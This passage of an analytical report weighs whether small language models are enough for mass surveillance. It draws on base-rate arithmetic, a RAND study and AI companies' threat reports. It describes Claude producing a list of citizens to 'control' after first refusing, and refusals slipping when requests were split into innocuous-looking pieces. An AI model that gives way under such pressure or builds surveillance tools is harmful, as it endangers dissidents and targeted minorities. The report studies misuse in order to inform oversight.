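Suppose 3,000 of the day's 300 million messages are about organizing the fare protests. The ministry's model has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It finds 2,700 of the 3,000 messages. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 299,997,000, or about 3 million.

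precision = 2,700 / (2,700 + 3,000,000) = 0.0009, or 0.09 percent

Only about one flagged message in 1,100 concerns the protests. If an officer takes one minute to read each flagged message, the ministry would need about 6,250 people working eight-hour days. At $10 an hour, they would cost $500,000 a day, more than 160 times the cost of the computing.

On a benchmark in which half the texts were relevant, the same model would have a precision of 99 percent and an F1 of 0.94, better than most of the scores in published classification tests. Its precision is far lower in the population because only one message in 100,000 is relevant. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

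The usual benchmarks are far too small to show whether a model's false-flag rate is as low as nine in a million. If a model makes no false flags on 2,000 irrelevant texts, a standard statistical rule supports only the conclusion that its true rate is probably below 3 in 2,000, or 0.15 percent. A rate of 0.15 percent would still produce 450,000 false flags a day. To be reasonably sure that a model reached nine in a million, a ministry would need to test it on hundreds of thousands of labelled ordinary messages, and repeat the test whenever the way people talk changed.

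The cheapest remedy is to check the flagged messages again. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its errors independently.

| | Relevant messages flagged | Irrelevant messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 2,700 | 3,000,000 | 0.09% |
| After two checks | 2,430 | 30,000 | 7.5% |
| After three checks | 2,187 | 300 | 88% |

Two checks reduce the number of officers needed to read the messages to 68, and three reduce it to about five. Each check also misses some relevant messages, and after three the system has missed 813 of the 3,000. Later checks cost little because they cover few messages. Even with a flagship model at $5 per million tokens and 100 tokens per message, the second check would cost about $1,500 a day, half as much as the first pass. A frontier model might be worth using for this check, but the operator would have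 to send its provider 3 million suspicious messages a day.

It is optimistic to assume that the two models' errors are independent, however, because models that read the same sentence tend to make the same mistakes. If someone writes "I'm going to burn the station down if this train is late again", the second model may also take it literally, especially if developers trained both on similar text. Suppose a tenth of the false flags are messages that any model would misjudge if it saw only the text. Then all 300,000 of these remain after the second check, along with 1 percent of the other 2.7 million. That leaves 327,000 false flags, which a third check of the same kind would hardly reduce, and precision is 0.7 percent instead of the 7.5 percent calculated under independence.

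Correlated errors do less harm to recall. The messages that the first model recognized are probably the obvious ones, so the second model is likely to recognize more than 90 percent of them.

A better second check uses different information, such as whether the sender phones known organizers or was near the last protest. Using location records avoids errors caused by misreading a joke, but it introduces others, such as implicating everyone who lives near the station.

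Cameras have the same problem on a larger scale. If a model raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, Patel's 10 million frames a second would produce 864,000 false alarms a day.

### One error rate, two kinds of operator

Counting people instead of messages makes the result look worse. With 30 messages a day and a 1 percent false positive rate, the chance that the first check wrongly flags a given person at least once in a day is:

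1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

Over a month, 99.99 percent of the ten million people would have at least one false flag, leaving only about 1,200 without one. Even after two independent checks, about two-thirds of the population would have at least one false flag within a year. In practice the errors would cluster, so people who use a lot of slang or write in a minority language might be flagged every week, and others never.

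A court has to judge each person individually. After two checks, about 12 out of 13 flags are wrong, so a judge who knew the error rate should treat a flag as, at most, a reason to look further. A prosecutor would need other evidence against each person, and gathering it would bring back much of the work the system was supposed to save.

A repressive agency is more likely to compare the list with having no list. If its officers read messages at random, one in 100,000 would be about the protests. Among messages flagged after one check, one in 1,100 is about the protests, and after two checks one in 13 is, which is about 7,500 times better than chance. If the agency can question only 200 people a day, it can start with those who have the highest scores. Dealing with innocent people on the list takes some officers' time, but false flags can also be useful to the agency, because a file on almost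 everyone gives it a pretext whenever it wants one.

Even this agency must limit its errors, because fear changes people's behaviour only if they believe that keeping quiet will keep them safe. If the police mostly arrest people who have done nothing, staying away from protests offers little protection, and the arrests may create new opponents. A regime that wants obedience therefore still needs some accuracy, though much less than a court does.

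### Puri's study of small models

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper published in January by the research organization RAND, is the most detailed study of what people could do with small models and ordinary hardware. It argues that rules focused on large amounts of computing power leave serious gaps, because models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can now cause harm that once required much larger ones.

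Puri downloaded the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Each score was the model's average on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For several score levels, Puri took the models that had exceeded the level by a given date and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. By this measure, the size needed for a score of 35 percent fell roughly tenfold in a year.

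The best score on the leaderboard was 52 percent, so 35 percent was a middling result. The newest Llama models in the data date from late 2024, so the trend describes an earlier period than the publication date suggests. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, and that a high score doesn't necessarily make a model useful. None of the six tests measures a task like picking out protest messages.

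The study then estimates the computing power needed for four harmful campaigns, each modelled on a real case:

- fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees of one company, like those that cost the network equipment maker Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015
- about 65,000 social-media posts over two weeks, the output of a network of fake accounts during the Brexit debate
- 100,000 fake nude images, based on the DeepNude app
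- phone calls in a cloned voice, with the model answering in real time

Puri broke each campaign into steps, such as writing one post or generating one image, and measured the work each step required on a V100, an NVIDIA chip from 2017. The models included Mistral 7B for text and Whisper for speech. Puri added up this work, divided it by the time available, and repeated the calculation many times with different assumptions about length, quantity and model size. Puri then widened the resulting ranges tenfold in each direction to allow for anything left out.

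One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra could handle most of each range, and neither is subject to US export controls. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates, and Puri says they would cost thousands of dollars on eBay. These calculations don't show that the campaigns would work, and Puri admits that it is "yet not totally proven" that models of this size are good enough. But the paper cites experiments in which 7-billion-parameter models wrote political messages as persuasive as those of many larger models.

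The four campaigns are a weaker comparison for mass surveillance than they may seem, because all four produce content rather than monitor it. A few thousand good fakes can do great damage, but mass surveillance has to process everything people write. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two calculations per parameter for each token, so labelling the 300 million messages with an 8-billion-parameter model would take hundreds of times more computing every day than the largest version of the Brexit campaign needs in total.

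Puri also explains why governments can't simply lower their computing thresholds to catch small models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train as potential systemic risks. A limit low enough to stop the four campaigns would also catch much ordinary work. The study estimates the computing needed for five examples, in trillions of calculations.

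| Ordinary work | Trillions of calculations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a day's email at a 1,000-person company | 100–1,000 |
| Recognizing objects for four hours in a self-driving car | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a system to recommend advertisements | 1–10 million |

Puri claims that every one of these uses takes more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, which seems too strong. By the same rule of thumb, even the smallest version of the Brexit campaign would take about 10,000 trillion calculations, well above the figures for the call centre and the email screening. The argument still holds, though, because the computing requirements of harmful and ordinary uses overlap. A regulator that limited computing power enough to block the fake accounts would also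 block the protein research.

Puri acknowledges that surveillance is partly an exception, because the threat grows with scale and limits on computing power would therefore reduce the damage. The calculations suggest that this is true of cameras but not of text. Running a large model on every American camera would take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which a government would struggle to buy unnoticed, especially under export controls. Reading a small country's messages takes a few dozen chips, fewer than some universities own.

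## Systems described in AI companies' threat reports

Much of the evidence about how operators have actually used AI models for surveillance comes from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on customers they have banned for misuse. The reports describe one monitoring tool whose code referred to an 8-billion-parameter model, and a national system in Mali that ran on local models of unknown size. They also describe operators who sent their material to Anthropic's Claude, although using a local model would have prevented Anthropic from seeing it.

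### What a company can see

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company produces a threat report. An investigation starts when the company's detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources point to suspicious activity. Investigators review the activity to work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts, adjusts its safeguards and sometimes shares what it learned with governments, other companies and the public.

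The companies' investigators mostly work from what the user typed or uploaded, the model's replies and details of the account. They can see a user ask for a program that reads text messages, but once the user copies it to another computer, the investigators can't see whether it runs, whose messages it reads or which model it uses. They have to infer this from what the user mentioned, and users may exaggerate, especially in a sales pitch or a report to their superiors.

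A model that helps build a surveillance system writes code, plans or sales material, and may never process an intercepted message. Only a model that runs inside the system does surveillance analysis, turning data about people into labels, summaries or dossiers, so only that model's size bears directly on whether small models are enough.

### A monitoring tool that named Llama 3.1 8B

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote in Chinese, were active during mainland business hours and seemed to type their prompts by hand. They were promoting the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", which supposedly collected posts from platforms such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit and searched them for calls to protest about human rights in China. They had ChatGPT proofread texts in which they claimed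 to have sent the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

One account used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to belong to this tool. The code most often specified "llama3.1:8b", Meta's 8-billion-parameter open-weight model, to do the analysis and write the output. It ran the model through Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own computer. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models.

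This is the most direct evidence in the threat reports that an operator considered a small model sufficient. Llama 3.1 8B did badly in Meher's test on terrorist attacks, but recognizing a call to join a demonstration is probably much easier.

But the developer may have used the small model only for testing. Developers can start with a model that fits on a laptop and later switch to a larger one on a server, and with Ollama this may take little more than changing the model's name in the code. OpenAI does not know whether, how or where anyone deployed the code, and could not verify the sales descriptions. The case does not show how accurate the tool was or whether any embassy received its results.

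The group also uploaded screenshots of English documents, including announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities, for ChatGPT to translate and analyze. This was close to the work the Qianyue tool was supposed to do. The group may have used ChatGPT partly because Llama 3.1 8B can't read images, though convenience would also explain it.

### Proposals without a known system

Other users asked ChatGPT for documents about surveillance systems that may not exist. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), published that October, covers users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One asked for promotional material and project plans for a social-media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms for ethnic, religious and political content and for what the user called extremist speech. The user did not use ChatGPT for any of the monitoring.

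Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people in a high-risk category, which the proposal did not define, were travelling. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build it, and OpenAI does not know what technology the user had in mind. Despite its name, the system might not need an AI model, since ordinary database software can compare bookings with a list of names.

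One user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT found only public information, which answered neither question. A third user had it find and summarize each day's news relevant to China, including news about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar request. Users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system to watch online opinion. The system would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", keep logs, download videos for bulk analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, and offered no ideas for collecting it.

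These requests are evidence that people wanted such systems or wanted to sell them. They don't show how large a model the work requires, because outsiders don't know which model, if any, would do the reading.

### Status reports from Chinese law enforcement

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a much larger effort that took place mostly outside ChatGPT. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a set of campaigns to silence critics in China and abroad. According to one report, 300 operators in the user's province took part. Other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user described more than 100 tactics, such as filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended and spreading a fake obituary of a living activist, Jie Lijian.

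According to these status reports, the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing content and internal paperwork. They seem to have relied mainly on open-weight models running locally, most of them Chinese. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI does not say which model did which task and could not confirm that the teams used any of them. Even if the teams did experiment with these models, that would not show that they relied on them every day.

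The models could have been small or large, because each name covers a range of sizes. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and would take up about 336 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. But DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's output and released them in sizes from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and people often call those "DeepSeek-R1" too. Qwen2.5 comes in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The teams may have used a laptop or a server room, either of which a provincial police force could afford.

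OpenAI found public traces of some of the campaigns the user described. For example, an X account calling itself the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" had posted an obituary in August 2023. Such matches make the status reports more believable, but they can't confirm the claims about AI models, because monitoring someone's posts leaves no public trace. An official who writes to superiors about a new AI project also has a reason to exaggerate how advanced it is.

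The same user had asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the operators had probably used locally hosted Chinese models. OpenAI may have told reporters this, but its published account of the campaign gives no direct evidence for it. Even if the operators did use such models, a propaganda campaign would reveal little about surveillance analysis.

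### Mali's Lakana 360

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the clearest example of a system built with one model and run on others. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, built a platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE). The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's national mobile networks. Anthropic calls Claude the project's "primary engineering workforce".

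The lowest layer of the platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Other parts of the system analyze the people behind them:

- It recognizes a person's voice across different SIM cards, so changing cards is not enough to hide.
- It flags people who use encryption or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet traffic.
- It infers when people may be meeting in secret.
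- It keeps watch lists tied to particular areas on a map.
- It matches people against the national biometric civil registry and other state registers.

A language model can then write an intelligence dossier on any phone number that ANSE chooses.

Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. The dossier component originally required a warrant, but the operator asked to have that requirement removed. It became a "national pipeline", with the legal check off by default and no limit on how long it keeps data. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil-society groups. Anthropic does not connect any specific detention to Lakana.

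The platform ran entirely on ANSE's side, using local models. Anthropic gives neither their names nor their sizes, and the number of SIM cards is no guide to them, because the language model's workload depends on how many dossiers officers request. Suppose they request 1,000 a day, and each takes 20,000 tokens, including the records that the model reads:

1,000 × 20,000 = 20 million tokens

At the speeds NVIDIA measured, one H100 chip running Llama 3.1 8B would process them in about nine minutes, and four chips running the 70-billion-parameter version would take about 24. Writing a long dossier is slower than giving the short answers in NVIDIA's test, but even at a tenth of the speed, the larger model would finish in about four hours. ANSE could therefore run a fairly large model on a single server.

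Much of Lakana may not depend on a language model. Matching voices takes a specialised audio model, while watch lists and registry searches are mostly database work. The phone number and the civil registry can also identify people, which is one of the harder tasks for a language model working from text alone. A mediocre language model could produce worse dossiers, but the rest of the platform could still be almost as dangerous.

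The quality of the dossiers is unknown. The platform captures voice calls, but Anthropic does not say whether the platform also transcribes them. If it does, the transcripts of calls in Bambara are probably full of errors, judging by the tests that Diallo and colleagues ran.

Anthropic's account is inconsistent about what Claude did. In a summary of trends, the company writes that Claude designed the software and did not analyze the dossiers. In the description of the case, it writes that the consultant "directed Claude to generate intelligence dossiers on any tasked phone number". The quoted sentence probably describes what Claude programmed the platform to do. It also mentions that the system does not ask ANSE users for valid legal process, which is a feature of the software, and according to the case description, local models run the platform. Claude may still have written some dossiers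 on real or invented people while the consultant was testing the software.

Traoré (2026) reported in *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l’utilisation de l'IA Claude* that Malian intelligence was using Claude to monitor the 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's account more likely means that a consultant used Claude to build the platform that monitors them. If so, the ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for programming but left the platform running.

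### Operators who used Claude for analysis

Seven other operations in Anthropic's report used Claude to process information about people, and not only to write software.

| Operator | What went into Claude | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial vendor, or someone acting for it | Social-media posts, about 25 at a time | Users' locations, demographic groups and political leanings, with confidence ratings |
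| Probable contractor for Chinese state security | Messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels | Profiles of people who might be open to recruitment or pressure |
| Chinese religious affairs intelligence office | Material in several languages | Thousands of investigations a month |
| Chinese police and state security users | Online posts, government records and lists of activist groups | Daily reports, and the names of 10 citizens to "control" |
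| Probable contractor for Chinese officials | 15 to 30 or more articles a day | Briefings that scored each item's political sensitivity |
| Iranian security unit | 155,216 tweets | A list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts |
| Iran-linked actor | Public information about people on an existing target list | Profiles of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora |

The volumes were small compared with those in a national system. If each of the 155,216 tweets took 100 tokens, reading them all would cost about $1.55 at $0.10 per million tokens, or $78 at $5. Claude may not have read every tweet, because the Iranian unit ran a social-network analysis, and ordinary software can work out who interacts with whom. But Claude probably did at least some of the reading, since Anthropic writes that the operator gave it a large volume of posts and asked it to assess opposition sentiment.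 In its summary, Anthropic describes the same work as covering "hundreds of thousands" of posts, which overstates the exact figure it gives later.

Some of the work was small enough in volume to do without automation, since one person can read 30 articles in a day. The contractor who produced the briefings seems to have valued Claude for writing them in the right bureaucratic form. Claude's instructions included changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and putting quotation marks around "human rights violations". A small model could make simple substitutions like these, but Hilbig's tests suggest that it would fall further behind larger models on long and complicated instructions.

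The religious affairs office produced far more. According to Anthropic, an operation that once employed many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. Claude filled in templates covering each person's scandals, China-related activities and "grab handles", meaning weaknesses officials could exploit.

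Anthropic does not define an "investigation", and it gives the monthly total only in its summary. Anthropic thinks one person probably ran the work. If that person produced 2,000 investigations in a month of 22 eight-hour days, they could spend about five minutes on each. That is enough time to skim a dossier but not to check its sources, so a made-up scandal could easily stay in someone's file.

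The recruitment of Uyghurs in Syria is the case where a capable hosted model most plausibly made a difference. The operator, who did not speak Arabic, extracted messages with other software, then used Claude to link identities across platforms and identify people who were under financial stress or separated from their families. Some had relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could use as leverage. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated replies as they arrived. It also played the role of an Arabic-speaking consultant, checking the dialect, military vocabulary and psychological approach. It refused several requests, including help with covert interrogation and creating large numbers of fake personas.

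A small model could probably have done part of this, such as finding messages that mention debt. Keeping up a deception in a regional dialect for several days is much harder, and none of the benchmarks discussed earlier measures it. Anthropic describes the operation as the most mature in its report. It has low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

The users linked to Chinese police and state security included a police academy student, a municipal cyber police unit and a state security bureau. Claude refused the student's first request, for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After more prompting, it produced a document naming 10 private citizens for measures such as interrogation, close monitoring or being stopped from petitioning the authorities. The cyber police unit had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming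 agent, collect posts, query a government database and send daily reports to supervisors. The state security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and turned its workflow into a manual for using AI.

S2T's platform was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets. Anthropic's list of technical indicators mentions a "synthetic training corpus" and the operator's own classifier. S2T may have been using Claude to create examples for training another model, although Anthropic does not explain what the corpus was for. If so, S2T could eventually have replaced Claude with a small classifier on its own machines. GLiNER-BioMed used a similar method, training a small extractor on a larger model's labels.

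All of these operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and none used Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. Sabin (2026) concludes in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that governments did not need Anthropic's most powerful models to expand their surveillance significantly. This is fair for Anthropic's products, but it does not extend to a model on a laptop, because even Haiku, the smallest of the three, is a hosted model of undisclosed size. Anthropic also does not report which model operators used for each surveillance task. Some operators may have had no opportunity to use Fable or Mythos-class models, which are newer.

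### Why operators split building from running

An agency could have several reasons to build a surveillance system with a hosted model and run it on a local one. Building a national platform requires a model that can design and debug a lot of connected software, while writing a dossier mostly means summarizing records. Building can also end, or at least slow down, once the system works. An agency that ran its system on Claude would have to send Anthropic sensitive data every day and could lose the service at any moment.

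Models are also less likely to refuse requests for code. Claude refused the Iranian security units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it did not refuse many of their requests for surveillance software. In another Iranian case, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the user split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development.

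Lakana fits the pattern clearly. The Qianyue tool fits it if someone deployed the code with Llama. In a similar case from Anthropic's report, a Chinese military researcher used Claude to build targeting software and connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. The "cyber special operations" fit less well, because ChatGPT edited reports about them but is not known to have built any of their surveillance tools.

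Some systems built with a hosted model may not need a language model of any size to run. An Iranian unit based in Qom used Claude to build a Firefox extension that collected people's identities from social networks. Another Iranian operator used Claude to design parts of a platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers.

Secrecy does not always determine which model operators use for analysis. One operator gave Claude messages from WhatsApp groups, and a police unit had it query a government database, although both could presumably have used a Chinese open-weight model. Claude may have done the work better or been easier to use. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI likewise could not determine why its Chinese users had chosen American models. The accounts in its October 2025 report appeared to belong to individual employees, with no sign that their institutions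 had adopted ChatGPT on a large scale, so some of these users may have chosen it themselves.

Restricting access to more capable models may slow the development of surveillance systems, even if small models are enough to run them. Lakana can run without Claude, but without Claude it might have taken much longer to build, or required a team that the consultant did not have. Open-weight models can also write software, and Anthropic does not estimate how far the consultant would have got with one of them.

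### Operators who never appear

An operator who uses only local models never appears in these reports, because no company receives the prompts. The number of published cases therefore can't show how common local models are. The reports would also underrepresent operators who only ask for help with code if companies catch a smaller share of them than of operators who send data for analysis.

| How the agency works | Agencies | Caught |
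|---|---|---|
| Uses only local models | 60 | 0 |
| Builds with a hosted model, runs a local one | 20 | 5 |
| Uses a hosted model for analysis | 20 | 10 |

Two-thirds of the agencies in the published cases would use a hosted model for analysis, although the true share among all agencies is one in five. The published cases would be the same if 600 agencies used only local models instead of 60.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that some operators have moved to open-source models after being caught, and that the company can no longer follow their work. A company may never notice operators who split their requests into harmless-looking pieces.

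The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones, and warns that they are not typical of misuse. OpenAI calls its October 2025 cases a "limited snapshot". Both companies also have an interest in how readers see the cases. OpenAI, for example, uses them to argue for what it calls "democratic AI" over China's version of AI.

The reports also cover a skewed set of countries. OpenAI does not allow access from China, and Anthropic restricts access by region too, so a Chinese police officer may break the rules just by logging in. A police force elsewhere might analyze similar data under a contract the provider has approved. The provider would not count that work as misuse or include it in a threat report, however intrusive it was.

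## Systems documented by leaks, public records and reporting

Evidence about surveillance systems also comes from sources other than AI companies. Intelligence officers have described some systems to journalists, researchers have found files from others on unprotected servers, and governments list a few in public inventories. This evidence confirms that states use language models to sort, translate and summarize material about people, but it does not show that any particular system runs on a small model, and it includes almost no error rates.

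| System | Task | Model | Where it runs | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Unit 8200 | Transcribing, translating and sorting intercepted Arabic | "Smaller" language models, unnamed | Not stated, though the unit's internal system is offline | Unnamed intelligence sources |
| US immigration tip line | Summarizing and categorizing tips | Commercial models, unnamed | Not stated | Official inventory |
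| Leaked Chinese dataset | Sorting articles by topic | Unnamed | Unknown | Articles and prompts, but no confirmed user |
| GoLaxy, China | Profiling politicians, tracking opinion | DeepSeek for some functions, version unclear | Not stated | Leaked reports and a client list |
| Chinese police platforms | Analyzing police data, drafting documents | DeepSeek, size mostly unclear | Mostly not stated | Police announcements and journals |
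| Mobile Fortify, US | Identifying faces | Face recognition | Not stated | Official inventory, press reports |

### Intercepted calls in the West Bank

The best evidence that an intelligence agency relies on modest language models comes from Israel. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, is mainly about a large model that the army's Unit 8200 was building, but it also reports that the unit already used smaller ones to classify information, transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. Two sources said these smaller models helped the army find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that searches for words suggesting "troublemaking", and said the army had used language models to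 predict who might throw stones during a raid.

Commanders who don't know Arabic can now read the translated intercepts and pick people to arrest without waiting for the unit's language centres. Intelligence sources said arrests had become much more frequent as a result. One said the reason is sometimes just that a division commander "wants 100 arrests per month". The sources worried more about the number of arrests than about the models' accuracy, because a vague suspicion can be enough to put someone in administrative detention for six renewable months without charge or trial.

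However, "smaller" only means smaller than the model under development. +972 gives no parameter counts or error rates for any of these language models. It reports a 10 percent error rate for Lavender, a separate system that put tens of thousands of Palestinians on a "kill list" because they had characteristics it associated with militants. That figure does not measure how well the unit's models translate or classify phone calls.

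The new model could itself be small by the standard used here. One source said the unit had trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. A common rule of thumb for training a model from scratch is 20 tokens of text per parameter. Assuming two tokens per Arabic word, that gives:

100 billion × 2 / 20 = 10 billion parameters

A model of that size would fit on a laptop, so the "large" model might not be very large. But the unit may have started with a much larger existing model and trained it further on the Arabic text. The unit's model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

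The project's apparent leader, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, said in a lecture that the unit built its own model because OpenAI had refused to give it direct access to a model or let it integrate one into its offline system. Existing models also handled only standard Arabic, not spoken dialects. Private phone calls are a rare source of dialect, so a conversation about meeting someone outside a school was useful for training even though it had no intelligence value. As with Bambara, suitable recordings may have mattered more than a larger model.

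### Tips to US immigration officers

According to the US Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory*, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a language model since May 2, 2025 to process tips that people send through its website. The model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever language the tip is in, and recommends a category from a fixed list. The data company Palantir supplied the system.

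The department describes the models as "commercially available" and says nobody trained them further on agency data. That description could fit a hosted frontier model or a small one that Palantir runs as part of its product. Judging by the benchmarks, a small model could probably summarize a short English tip fairly well, though rare languages would be harder. The inventory entry doesn't give the number of tips or any measure of accuracy.

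Analysts see the summary before the details. If someone writes that they "think" a neighbour is using false papers, and the model leaves out the doubt, the analyst starts with a firmer accusation than the sender made. A wrong category could also delay an urgent tip or move a spiteful one up the queue.

The department nevertheless classes the system as "not high-impact". Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that a system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The department rated 35 of its law enforcement systems as high-impact. The lower rating for the tip system makes sense if analysts read each tip carefully and decide for themselves, but much less sense if they mostly rely on the summaries.

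FedScoop reports that another Palantir tool, ELITE, uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants.

### A dataset with 38 categories

Leaked files can show the exact instructions given to a model without identifying the model. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes hundreds of gigabytes of data that Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari newsletter, found on an unsecured server linked to the Chinese search company Baidu. The data consists of articles published mostly in 2024, each with the same prompt for a language model. Under this prompt, the model must act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and put the article into one of 38 categories, for use in monitoring public opinion. Military information, social developments and current affairs have the highest priority.

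The categories, which include sports and culture, group articles by subject rather than loyalty, so official announcements can end up in the same category as complaints. One article under social developments gave advice to families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. A system that finds such articles is useful to a censor, but a person or another model still has to decide which of them to suppress.

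China Media Project pasted the prompt into Baidu's Ernie Bot, which returned a category as instructed. This shows that an ordinary chatbot can follow the prompt, but not which model the dataset's owner used. It is also unclear whether the labels were the final product or training material for another model. If they were training material, a small classifier may do the daily classification.

The owner is also unknown. China Media Project could not confirm that the data was Baidu's, although it later writes as if it were. Baidu rents out cloud servers, so a customer may have put the files there.

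Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts the dataset at 133,000 items and 300 gigabytes. That is more than two megabytes per item, over a hundred times the size of a typical article's text, so much of the data must be something else. If each article took 3,000 tokens, including the instructions, a single H100 chip running Llama 3.1 8B could process them all in about three hours at the speed NVIDIA measured. Quality would be a better reason than volume to use a larger model, since Hilbig found that local models fell further behind on tasks with many labels. Even the model the owner used, whichever it was, put articles about officials sentenced for corruption into two different categories.

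### GoLaxy's profiles of Taiwan

GoLaxy is a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson made its internal papers public in *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive at Vanderbilt University. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, analyzed the 399 pages, and The Online Citizen summarized the analysis in *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy's database contained 170 detailed profiles of Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, nearly one for every person on the island. It also recorded each political party's "attitude toward China". One report tracked 634,448 pieces of online content before Taiwan's elections in January 2024.

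GoLaxy was doing this kind of work long before today's language models existed. Ohlberg (2026) found in *Outsourcing Influence* that the company was already selling a system for monitoring public opinion in 2009. In the leaked documents, GoLaxy claims to have sorted through 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users around the time of the 2020 national security law and picked out about 3,000 key actors. If that is true, it must have used older methods, such as keyword searches and maps of who follows whom.

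The role of newer models is less clear. Ohlberg reports that GoLaxy and other companies claim DeepSeek has made their monitoring more effective. The Record, which interviewed Benson, describes GoLaxy using DeepSeek for fake online personas, which is propaganda rather than surveillance analysis. Neither account identifies the version of DeepSeek or shows that DeepSeek wrote the politicians' profiles.

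Some of the papers describe plans, including a GoLaxy project to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into hardliner, friendly, swing and objective groups, with at least 1,000 people in each. This quota would force the system to fill every group even if the articles gave little evidence of what someone believed.

There is stronger evidence that GoLaxy had customers than that its profiles were accurate. A project overview lists the Cyberspace Administration of China and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan as active clients. Doublethink Lab identified four social-media accounts that it is confident GoLaxy ran, partly because company engineers had followed or befriended two of them. However, some of the material was apparently a sales pitch to senior figures at the Academy. Goldstein and Benson report in a Salt Lake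 Tribune essay (2025) that GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan.

Accounts of the leak also differ. The essay says GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress, and The Record says at least 117 Republican members. The Online Citizen describes a template covering all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. All three could be true, but someone may have mistaken the 117 in "117th Congress" for a number of people.

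### DeepSeek in Chinese police work

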